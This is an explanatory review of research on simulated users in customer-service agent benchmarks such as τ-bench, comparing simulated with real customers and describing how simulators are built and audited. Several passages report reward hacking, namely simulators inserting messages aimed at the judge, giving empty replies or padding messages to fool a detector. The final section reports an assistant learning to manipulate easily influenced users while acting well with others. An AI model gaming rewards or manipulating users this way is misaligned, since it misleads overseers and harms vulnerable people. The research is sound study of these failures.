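The best-known test of customer-service agents, τ-bench, uses simulated customers. In 2026, two groups of researchers replaced the simulated customers with real people, and the agents did worse overall.

### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has one language model play a customer and another play the company's agent. The simulated customer gets a short paragraph of instructions. As in LOGIGEN's tasks, the agent has a company policy to follow and tools for using the company's database. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 tasks about flights. In one retail task, the customer's instructions are to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but to exchange only the thermostat if no full-size, backlit keyboard with clicky switches is in stock.

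A program then compares the final database with the correct one and, for some tasks, looks for certain text in the agent's replies, such as the amount of a refund. The agent either passes or fails the whole task, so one that exchanges the thermostat correctly but picks the wrong keyboard fails.

Yao and colleagues also measure reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent passes the same task *k* times in a row. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time has a 43% chance of passing it eight times in a row (pass^8). In 2024, GPT-4o passed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%.

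Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the benchmark's successors still use simulated customers. One is τ²-Bench, which Zeng and colleagues used to test LOGIGEN. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, September 2026) goes further and requires AI systems to build a whole customer-service agent from a business's records, but it also scores the finished agent with simulated customers.

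Some of the original tasks are faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, or about 26 of the 165. In these tasks the database should stay unchanged, for example because the agent should refuse to refund a non-refundable ticket. Optimising an agent for this score could therefore train it to refuse requests about flights, whoever played the customer.

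### 451 people play the customer

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, gave them the simulated customer's instructions, and had them talk to an agent running on GPT-5.2. Three people tried each of the 165 tasks. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. The agent passed 63.6% of its conversations with people and a higher share with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues describe such simulated customers as an "easy mode" for the agent.

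The participants may have been easier than real customers too. They had no refund of their own at stake, and the researchers used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which participants strayed from their instructions or invented details. But real customers know their own orders better than someone reading from a sheet.

The simulated customers differed from real ones in four ways. First, they were less terse and more polite. About 29% of real customers' messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer. A polite word such as "please" or "thanks" appeared in 15% of real customers' messages and 49% of GPT-4o's.

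People also give out information a little at a time. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, a participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", got an authentication error and later could not say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the question in full sentences, added unprompted that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

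Simulators also sound more or less certain than real customers. GPT-4o hedges in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people. While trying to exchange a luggage set, for example, it wrote that it might be cursed with bad luck. UserLM-8B, one of four models in the study specially trained to simulate users or sound human, expresses certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people. It also sometimes drops the customer role and introduces itself as a customer service agent.

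When the agent makes a mistake, people are blunter than GPT-4o playing the customer. In a task about a trip from New York to Chicago, the agent pulled up the wrong booking, and the participant twice replied "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking for a different trip. GPT-4o switches to another plan in 19.1% of its messages, and people do so in 8.4% of theirs. These figures are rough because they include every message, not only those that follow a mistake.

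Simulated users also tend to ask for everything at once outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations in which people planned trips, meals, gifts or lessons with 1,856 simulated ones. People tended to build a plan step by step. Simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts.

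### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues summarise a simulator's resemblance to people in the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\big)$$

The four *D* scores cover communication style, information pattern, clarification and reaction to errors. Each is an average over several counts, such as the share of polite messages. If a count is *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, the score for it is

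$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

GPT-4o's politeness rate was 49.0%, against 15.3% for people, which gives a score of 48. When a behaviour is rare, the formula can give a low score for a small difference. In one comparison, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and a simulator never did, which gives a score of 0.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. The researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, find the difference in each band, and average the differences, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

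People score 92.7 when the researchers compare separate groups of them. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 42.3 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 11.3 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 13.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 5.9 |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 3.8 |
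| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 23.1 |
| **USI** | 92.7 | 76.0 | 16.7 |

Communication style and ratings account for about two thirds of the gap, and success rates account for very little. A developer who mainly wants to predict an agent's success rate might therefore choose a simulator with a low USI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a USI of only 60.3, but its calibration error is 0.081, the same as the error between groups of people.

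A newer or more capable model does not necessarily simulate customers more realistically. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 74.7, while the much later Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 61.7. The four specially trained models score between 46.9 and 67.2.

On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on these tasks. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the simulator showed less emotion. The USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

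### Satisfaction ratings and the pass mark

After each conversation, participants filled in a survey about the agent, and language models answered the same questions. GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as close to people's as the average model's, rated the experience much more favourably than people did. On a three-point scale of how human the agent seemed, its ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's, or 55% of the scale's range. It overrated the agent's overall performance by 18% of the scale and also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. However, it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

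Part of the difference may arise because participants saw the agent's intermediate reasoning and database searches on screen, which made the replies seem wordy to some of them. But a simulator this lenient is a problem for any reward based on simulated satisfaction. If the simulator already rates a robotic reply as natural, an agent earns little extra reward for writing a better one.

The database check avoids the problem of flattering ratings, but its results had almost no connection with what participants thought. They judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check and in at most 67% of those that passed. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.168. Ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were also nearly the same whether the agent passed or failed.

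The check is useful because customers cannot see the database. A customer told that a refund went to a gift card may not notice for days that the agent sent it elsewhere. The check can also rightly pass an agent whose customer leaves with nothing, and 81% of the conversations that participants marked as blocked by company policy passed. But it can fail an agent for a reasonable solution that differs from the prescribed one, and it doesn't measure how tiresome the conversation was. Training an agent only to pass the check therefore doesn't reward it for sparing the customer trouble, while training only on satisfaction gives little reward for getting the hidden details right.

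### Participants in four countries

Two months before the larger study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026) examined how results depend on who the customer is. The researchers first changed only the simulated customer, keeping GPT-4o as the agent. On the 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two tests could mistake this difference of up to 9 points for an improvement in the agent. The researchers caution that newer models may have been trained on the benchmark's tasks.

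For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the level by how many times the agent passed the task in five runs, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four tasks, with about 40 participants in most groups.

The agent passed 45.2% of conversations with the American participants, compared with 50.0% with the simulated customer. The difference is modest because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. With Americans, the agent passed only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed in three of the five simulated runs, but 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never passed in simulation.

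How the researchers chose the tasks probably explains some of the unexpected success on the hardest ones. They defined these as tasks with no simulated successes, so the result with people could only be the same or better. An agent with a true pass rate of 31% on a task will still fail it five times in a row about 16% of the time. The shortfall on moderately difficult tasks is harder to explain this way. Their 60% success rate in simulation was below the retail average, so chance alone would make a repeat look slightly better rather than much worse. Even so, with three tasks at each level, one unusual task could account for much of either result.

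The simulation matched some groups of customers better than others. The agent passed 50.6% of conversations with white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English, but 39.4% of those with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The overall difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The calibration error was 11.7 percentage points for the Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for the AAVE speakers.

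Only participants aged 18 to 34 allow a comparison between countries:

| Participants aged 18–34 | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, AAVE | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success between countries could be due to chance. A good average can still be misleading. For example, the agent did nearly as well with Indian participants as with young speakers of Standard American English, but the simulation was much worse at predicting which tasks it would pass with the Indian participants.

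Small changes to the simulator's instructions reduced the calibration error for some groups and raised it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use polite words sparingly, the error fell by 6.2 points for Indian participants and 4.9 for speakers of AAVE, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the Kenyan equivalent raised it for Kenyans by 8.6.

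The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They held the agent responsible for 48.9% of the simulated failures and the customer for 40.0%. In the conversations with people, those shares were 24.5% and 62.2%. Some participants may have misread their task sheets, which real customers do not have. Even so, a developer who studied only the simulated failures would focus on the agent's errors with its tools and see too little of the misunderstandings that people bring to a conversation.

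### How large the inflation is

The largest estimate comes from Phan and colleagues, who presented MIMESIS, a simulator trained on human conversations, in October 2026. They report that a GPT-5.5 agent passes 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% when a frontier model plays the customer. It passes about 48% when the customer is one of the small Qwen3.5 models that they later trained as users to make MIMESIS.

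| Comparison | Agent | With people | With simulated customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and colleagues, US participants | GPT-4o | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
| Phan and colleagues, frontier models | GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 82.4–84.4% |
| Phan and colleagues, untrained Qwen3.5 models | GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 47.6–48.7% |

The two figures of 63.6% are very probably the same measurement, because Phan and colleagues describe no human trial of their own and their other reference values for people also match those of Zhou and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues' participants talked to GPT-5.2, so some of the gap of about 20 points may be due to GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.2. The gap of up to 14 points is a safer estimate because the agent stayed the same.

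Seshadri and colleagues used a different agent and far fewer tasks, and found a gap of only 5 points. They also told every customer, real or simulated, to begin by giving an email address, which made it easier for the agent to identify them. In the larger study, identifying the customer was one of the steps where a terse participant had trouble and a talkative simulator did not.

The low results with the Qwen3.5 models do not mean that they imitate difficult customers well. All four specially trained simulators in the larger study also brought the agent's success rate below its rate with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complex role-play instructions, and a simulated customer that loses track of its request can make any agent fail. A simulator could even produce a success rate of exactly 63.6% by being too helpful in some conversations and confused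 in others.

### Wrong scores and wrong rankings

An inflated score matters most to a company that wants to know how many customers an agent will fail. A company choosing between two agents only needs to rank them correctly, and it still can if the simulator adds 14 points to both scores. The ranking can be wrong if easy simulated customers help one agent more than the other. For example, one agent might be excellent with the database but poor at drawing details out of people, while the other questions customers patiently but makes more database errors. The first would do better with talkative simulated customers, but the second might do better with real ones.

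Neither trial with people tested this, because each used a single agent. The most direct evidence comes from other kinds of task. *SimulatorArena* (2025) uses 909 conversations between people and assistants about maths tutoring and document writing to check whether simulated users rate assistants as people do. When the simulators had a profile of the user's background and writing style, the Spearman correlation with human judgements, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, reached 0.7 on both tasks.

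If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.7 means that the simulator and people agree about three quarters of the time on which of two items is better. That is enough to tell strong assistants from weak ones, but not to rank assistants of similar quality. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result covers only two narrow types of task. Neither requires an agent to apply a company's policy to a customer's request.

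The available evidence on customer service concerns whether simulators agree with one another. Phan and colleagues tested five versions of a small agent with nine simulated users. One version was untrained, one had trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and three had trained with MIMESIS. Of these three, one used the standard method, one used InfoPO, which rewards the agent for gaining information, and one received extra coaching. The table gives success rates on the customer-service tasks with four of the simulated users.

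| Simulated customer | Untrained | GPT-5.5 | MIMESIS | MIMESIS with InfoPO | MIMESIS with coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 21.2% | 19.4% | 26.1% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.2% | 15.2% | 16.4% | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 3.0% | 12.7% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 15.2% |
| Sotopia-7B | 3.0% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 7.9% |

Each trained version comes first with one of these customers. The version with coaching is the best of the four with Claude Sonnet 5 and the worst with Claude Opus 5, although the same company makes both models. Many of the differences could be due to chance, because a success rate of 17% on 165 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points. The gap between the trained versions and the untrained one is larger, and the untrained version comes last with all nine simulated users.

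Results from simulated users can be wrong about a large difference even when they all agree. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the assistant trained on plain role-play scored well above the untrained one with every simulated user, but people showed no clear preference. *SimulatorArena*'s encouraging correlation may likewise not hold for an agent trained extensively against simulated customers.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a way to check rankings without repeating a whole benchmark. Developers would use simulators to compare many agents, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and report whether the order of the agents stays the same.

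## Building and checking more realistic simulated users

Changing a role-played simulator's instructions did not reliably make it behave more like a person. Phan and colleagues at Meta instead trained a simulator, called MIMESIS. Like the WildChat simulator, it was trained on what people had typed to assistants, but its training also included what people reported thinking and practice at being difficult.

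### How MIMESIS learned to play a user

MIMESIS comes in two sizes, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Both first learned to predict the next human message in 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations and other records of human behaviour. The collections come from *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a project to train models that imitate people.

As a side effect, this stage made the model reason much less before it answered, because the records contain what people wrote but not what they were thinking. On one test, the original 9-billion-parameter model wrote a median of 540 words of reasoning and got 60.7% of the answers right. After the first stage, the median fell to 56 words and the score to 25.7%.

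The second stage used ThoughtTrace, a set of 2,155 conversations with people's reported thoughts, to train the model's private reasoning, which the assistant never sees. The finished simulator scored 63.0% on the same test, compared with 36.0% for a version trained further without the reported thoughts.

ThoughtTrace also supplied the difficult behaviours. GPT-5.6 marked the places in the conversations where a user made the assistant's work harder, and sorted them into 13 kinds. The most common, at 41%, was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. Adding requirements after the assistant had made progress accounted for 13%, and failing to answer a clarifying question for 11%. Other kinds include insisting on something impossible, contradicting oneself and leaving halfway through. Few of these involve ill will, since people often discover what they want only when they see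 a draft.

In the last stage, the model practised 24 tasks by reinforcement learning. One of them had it play customers in support conversations, with one of the 13 behaviours assigned in two thirds of cases and none in the rest. GPT-5.5 graded whether the behaviour occurred (*e*), whether it came at a suitable moment (*p*), whether the conversation sounded natural (*n*) and whether the customer kept to the facts of the scenario (*c*):

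$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

The simulator lost half its reward if it announced its behaviour instead of showing it. The larger model did this in 41% of its first attempts, with lines such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now...", but had largely stopped after 50 training steps. Keeping to the scenario's facts accounts for only a tenth of the reward, so a simulator that plays a difficult customer convincingly but contradicts them can still score 0.9. Even so, the larger model's grade for keeping to the task rose slightly during training.

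On τ-bench, the larger MIMESIS came close to reproducing how often an agent succeeds with real customers at each level of difficulty. Its calibration error was 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5 and 0.081 between groups of people. But in another test, an LLM judge could still tell its conversations from human ones about 89% of the time.

MIMESIS can also overdo a trait. In one τ-bench task, the customer is a private person who wants a cheaper desk lamp. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave both immediately. The larger MIMESIS model refused throughout and asked for a transfer, while the smaller one hesitated and then cooperated.

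Another of Phan and colleagues' examples shows a drawback of accurate imitation. An assistant wrongly told an English learner that it had added missing commas to their sentences. The real learner thanked the assistant, and so did MIMESIS. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, playing the same learner, all pointed out the mistake. MIMESIS imitated the learner more accurately, but an assistant in training would have learned more from the other models' objections.

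### Training an agent against MIMESIS

Phan and colleagues then trained an agent, Qwen3-8B, against fixed simulators. They used five of the eight environments from Qian and colleagues' UserRL, training once with GPT-5.5 as the user and once with the larger MIMESIS. They tested the agent in all eight environments with nine other simulated users.

The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. It averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5 and 18.5 for the untrained agent. Switching to MIMESIS therefore increased the gain from training by nearly half.

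A further version added the coach, which reads the simulator's thought and next message after each reply and writes a note on how the reply could have been better. A copy of the agent then rescores the same reply with the note in its input. If each word had probability *p* without the note and *q* with it, training reinforces the word with the weight

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + (p/q)^5}$$

A word that the note makes twice as likely has a weight of 0.97, and one that it makes half as likely has a weight of 0.03. The agent gets no notes after training. Coaching raised the average to 31.1.

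Scores differ widely between environments, which the averages do not show. The table gives the mean score over the nine simulated users, calculated from the paper's separate results. The mean for persuasion excludes Claude Opus 5, which refused to play its part.

| Environment | Untrained | GPT-5.5 | MIMESIS | MIMESIS with coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 6.4 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
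| Riddles | 18.2 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 31.3 |
| Finding a hidden rule | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| Customer service (τ-bench) | 2.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Persuasion | 44.0 | 34.6 | 43.7 | 45.0 |
| Working out intentions (not in training) | 174.6 | 164.9 | 192.9 | 185.0 |
| Guessing what the user has in mind (not in training) | 39.0 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 61.8 |
| Searching for answers (not in training) | 32.6 | 46.2 | 49.4 | 51.5 |

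MIMESIS helped most with finding a hidden rule and working out intentions. In customer service, where its realism is best documented, it added only 1.5 points. So a simulator that reproduces an agent's success rate with people may not be much better for training agents on the same task.

Oddly, the agent trained with GPT-5.5 was less persuasive than the untrained agent with all eight simulated users, even though it had practised persuasion. It may have learned arguments that work only on GPT-5.5, or it may have lost some of its persuasiveness while improving at other tasks. Its persuasion score with GPT-5.5 would help to distinguish these explanations, but Phan and colleagues do not report it. Training with MIMESIS avoided the loss but did not make the agent more persuasive than it was before training.

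Phan and colleagues acknowledge that transfer to people "remains untested" and that simulators from different companies may share biases. The untested transfer is a serious gap because the gains from Suh and colleagues' plain role-play did not clearly carry over to people. Phan and colleagues also say that none of their measures covers users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare. They single out persuasion, where the agent can earn its reward by acting against the user's interests.

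### Rewards for sounding human and for rating the assistant

Other researchers have changed what the simulator earns its own reward for. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had an LLM judge compare a simulated message with the one a particular person really wrote. The judge sees that person's earlier messages and gives a score *s* from 1 (the real message is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated message looks like the human one). The reward is

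$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

The cap at 5 stops the simulator from getting more reward by seeming more human than the real person. The researchers saw this happen in early runs and considered it reward hacking.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real message from each pair. In chats with assistants, participants picked the simulated message 57% of the time, give or take 5 points, compared with 50% for a simulator trained to match the content of the real message. In Reddit discussions, the rates for both simulators were close to 50%. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so 57% may mean that the simulator had learned to exaggerate what people take for human writing. The test covered only single messages, so it does not show whether the simulator would behave like a person throughout a conversation.

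In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained simulators that also rate the assistant. Before each message, the simulator writes a private assessment with a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a reaction. WildChat contains no such assessments, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred 238,636 of them from its conversations. Gemini labelled 14% of the reactions as criticism, 1% as praise and the rest as neutral.

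On SimulatorArena's conversations, the trained simulators' ratings correlated with real users' ratings at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-played simulators of the same sizes. At a correlation of 0.4, a simulator's ratings would rank two conversations in the same order as a person's a little under two thirds of the time.

The researchers used the ratings to train a small assistant, then checked its replies against lists of requirements. It met 41.4% of them, up from 28.8% before training. When an external judge supplied the reward instead, with the same simulator, it met 41.1%, a difference within the variation between test runs. Training without the judge took less than half as much computing, which is the clearer advantage.

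Relying on the simulator's ratings also removes a check, because a separate judge may detect bad work that the simulated user accepts. Without that judge, an assistant that finds a way to please the simulator earns the reward directly. Naous and colleagues tested their assistants with an LLM judge, so it is not known whether people would have liked them better.

### When the simulator games its own reward

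A simulator trained by reinforcement learning can be over-optimised in the same way as an assistant. Zhou and colleagues measured this in the *ODYSSIM* project. In one set of tasks, called Sotopia, two models act out a social situation, and an LLM judge scores qualities such as the effect on their relationship. Some simulators learned to insert statements aimed at the judge, for example that the relationship score should be perfect. These statements appeared in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. The researchers then used another language model to detect them and penalised the ones it detected, which brought the rate close to zero.

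In other tasks, the judge deducted points for each mistake in an imitation of a real person. Short, empty messages contain few mistakes, so the simulators learned to produce replies such as "I'm okay" and "I'm fine". These replies disappeared after Zhou and colleagues replaced the deductions with a broader marking scheme and, in one group of tasks, also rewarded replies of the right length that shared words with the real ones.

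The fall in the detected rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because training penalised exactly the behaviour the detector could identify. Results from a different judge suggest that some problem remained. In the project's own tests, where GPT-5-nano was the default judge in both training and testing, the finished simulator scored 49.2 on the hardest Sotopia tasks, compared with 31.9 for GPT-5.5 and 27.7 for an ordinary Qwen3-8B model. When Phan and colleagues ran the same benchmark with GPT-5.5 as judge, the simulator scored 39.1, GPT-5.5 70.9 and Qwen3-8B 58.7. GPT-5.5 may favour its own style, and other details may have differed between the two evaluations. But there is no obvious reason why either judge would favour Qwen3-8B, which scored far below the simulator in the first evaluation and far above it in the second.

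MIMESIS deserves the same caution. It scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 on *ODYSSIM*'s 23 tasks, but GPT-5.5 was the judge both when MIMESIS was trained and wherever the benchmark needed a judge.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards for naturalness. Training also rewards the simulator, UserLM-2.0, for conveying everything the user wants and for ending the conversation at the right time. The first version of the naturalness reward used a small detector trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones, and the simulator was rewarded when the detector mistook its messages for real ones. Within 75 training steps, the simulator was getting the maximum naturalness reward by writing much longer messages over fewer turns.

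The table gives the share of conversations that fooled at least one of three detectors in later tests.

| Reward for naturalness | Fooled a detector |
|---|---|
| None | 42.0% |
| Fixed detector | 11.3% |
| LLM judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| LLM judge, comparison with a real conversation | 24.5% |
| Detector retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |

Rewarding naturalness with a fixed detector or an LLM judge thus made the simulator less natural than not rewarding it at all. Retraining the detector worked much better, because it could learn to recognise each new way the simulator fooled it. But the simulator had already fooled a detector in 68.2% of conversations before reinforcement learning, so most of the improvement was in staying on task. The simulator also acquired some new habits, and a detector trained specially to recognise its conversations gave them an average 9% probability of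 being human, down from 25% before reinforcement learning.

Gul and colleagues count a conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the user's requirements, ends properly, avoids basic errors and is classified as human by at least one detector. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. An assistant trained on all of UserLM-2.0's conversations would therefore learn partly from the simulator's mistakes.

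### Checking whether the simulated user followed its instructions

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) scored how well seven simulated customers followed their instructions in 375 tasks about telecoms, flights, shopping and banking. GPT-5.5 was the agent throughout.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about six yes-or-no criteria for each task, based on the simulated customer's instructions. Another model checked the criteria, and Claude then used them to grade the conversations. The User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the customer met every criterion. This standard is strict because a customer that met each of six criteria 97% of the time, independently, would meet all six only 83% of the time. Scores ranged from 60% to 86%.

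The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on who played the customer. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the customer had broken its instructions.

The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, with 480 failures. One customer opened a telecoms conversation with a name and phone number, despite instructions to wait. On average, the agent's success rate was only 4 points lower when this happened, and in some combinations of customer and domain it was higher. Abandoning or changing the goal accounted for only 134 failures but lowered the success rate by 52 points.

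A developer who looks only at the agent's success rate will notice a simulated customer that forgets what it wants, but probably not one that volunteers too much information. In telecoms, for example, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, although Claude followed all its instructions in 47% of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 74%.

Early disclosure matters more in training. When the simulated customer revealed too much, the agent made about one fewer tool call per successful conversation and asked fewer questions, but it received the same reward. Training on such conversations would reward an agent for skipping steps it would need with real customers. Jain and Sandhu did not train any agents, so they did not measure the size of this effect.

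Their score misses some of the simulated customer's failures. In telecoms, a program can check whether the customer carried out the required actions on a simulated phone, such as turning off airplane mode. The customer missed at least one action in 54 of 658 conversations, but Claude marked every criterion as passed in 23 of those. The overall score also combines different kinds of faults. Leaving out the criteria on early disclosure moves Qwen3.6-35B from sixth place to third and Gemma-26B from fourth to last.

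Jain and Sandhu stress that the score measures obedience, not realism. Real people sometimes open with their phone number too.

### Planting faults to test the tests

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou and colleagues tested quality measures by planting faults. They used recordings of people working with agents on websites, games and documents. For each recording, a simulator replayed the user with a new agent, once normally and once with a planted fault. Both replays started with the same request, files and agent.

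Some of the ten faults distort comparisons between agents, for example by making the simulated user excuse one agent's errors. Others change the simulated user's general behaviour, for example by making it approve broken work, stop early or state every requirement at the start. The rest misrepresent the particular user being simulated by changing their goal, language or personality, dropping their requirements, or having them debug the agent's work.

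A set of measures counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its scores was reliably lower for the faulty replays. The measures from *SimulatorArena* detected six of the ten faults, as did those from SWE-Together, an evaluation based on programming sessions. VISTA, which checks whether simulated users stay consistent with their descriptions, detected five, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. All four missed the favouritism. The researchers' own set detected all ten, though they had designed it with these faults in mind.

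Detecting an average difference is easier than telling good simulations from bad ones. The next table shows how well the best score in each set separated groups of normal replays from groups in which every replay was faulty. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means the faulty replays tended to score higher.

| Planted fault | Zhou and colleagues' set | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together | User-Sim Index |
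|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring one agent | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Approving broken work | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Stopping early | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Stating everything at the start | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

VISTA's scores were almost always higher for simulated users that approved broken work. A developer who used these scores to choose training conversations would have kept the ones that reward an agent for broken work.

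The new measures fail in one row because the normal simulator wrote more messages than real users did. Cutting its conversations short brought their average length closer to the human figure, so the faulty replays looked more realistic.

Faults that affect only some replays are harder to find. When half of the replays approved broken work, the new measures of general behaviour scored 0.45, slightly worse than chance. Detecting faults from a single conversation is harder still. For faults that misrepresent the particular user, the best score reached only 0.62 at separating normal from faulty replays. A threshold strict enough to accept only 5% of the faulty replays would also have rejected 90% of the normal ones.

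### What an audit can certify

Zhou and colleagues test whether simulated users rank agents as real users do, whether they behave like real users as a group, and whether each one stays true to the person it represents. They ran the full test on six simulators, using 351 real sessions, and none came first in all three parts. *SimulatorArena*'s simulator was best at ranking agents, while the researchers' own was best on the other two. A developer therefore has to choose an audit that fits the simulator's purpose.

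Simulated customers need to resemble real ones if a test is meant to predict what will happen with real customers, such as how many of them an agent will fail. That resemblance has to include outcomes as well as style. When a test depends on the simulated customer holding something back until the agent asks, the simulator also needs to follow its instructions. Even if it follows them perfectly, it may still be more patient than any real customer.

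The most direct evidence that a simulator can be used to choose between agents is that it ranks them as people do, but the strength of this evidence depends on how the human ranking was made. Zhou and colleagues rank agents by users' reactions, adding a point each time a user accepts the work or ends the session and subtracting one for each correction or rejection. If users failed to notice that an agent's work was broken, the agent would rank highly, and an accurate simulator would rank it just as highly.

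These audits do not show that a simulator is safe to train against, because they do not cover the unusual conversations that training can produce. MIMESIS's low calibration error, for example, comes from conversations with a GPT-5.5 agent, not with the agents later trained against it. A developer could repeat the audit after training, testing the trained agent with both the simulator and some real people. If the agent had learned to exploit the simulator, its success rate should have risen more with the simulator than with the people.

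## Training on simulated thumbs-up: manipulation of the easily influenced

A simulated user can also teach an assistant to behave badly by responding much as some real people do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025, first released in November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used the simulated user's approval as the only reward. They gave some users a weakness, such as wanting to hear that one more bet would be fine, and the assistant learned to encourage it. When only 2% of users had such a weakness, the assistant learned to target them and behave well with everyone else.

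Approval is useful to companies as a training signal because users give it for free, it reflects how satisfied they are, and it can help adapt an assistant to each person. OpenAI added real users' thumbs-up to the reward for its April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

### From ratings to thumbs

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Williams and colleagues trained separate copies of it in four settings:

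- **Therapy:** the user describes a problem such as gambling, drug use or violent anger.
- **Booking:** the user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or ticket, but the booking tool always returns an error that the user cannot see.
- **Advice:** the user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as start smoking or skip medication.
- **Politics:** the user asks for an opinion in words that reveal their own.

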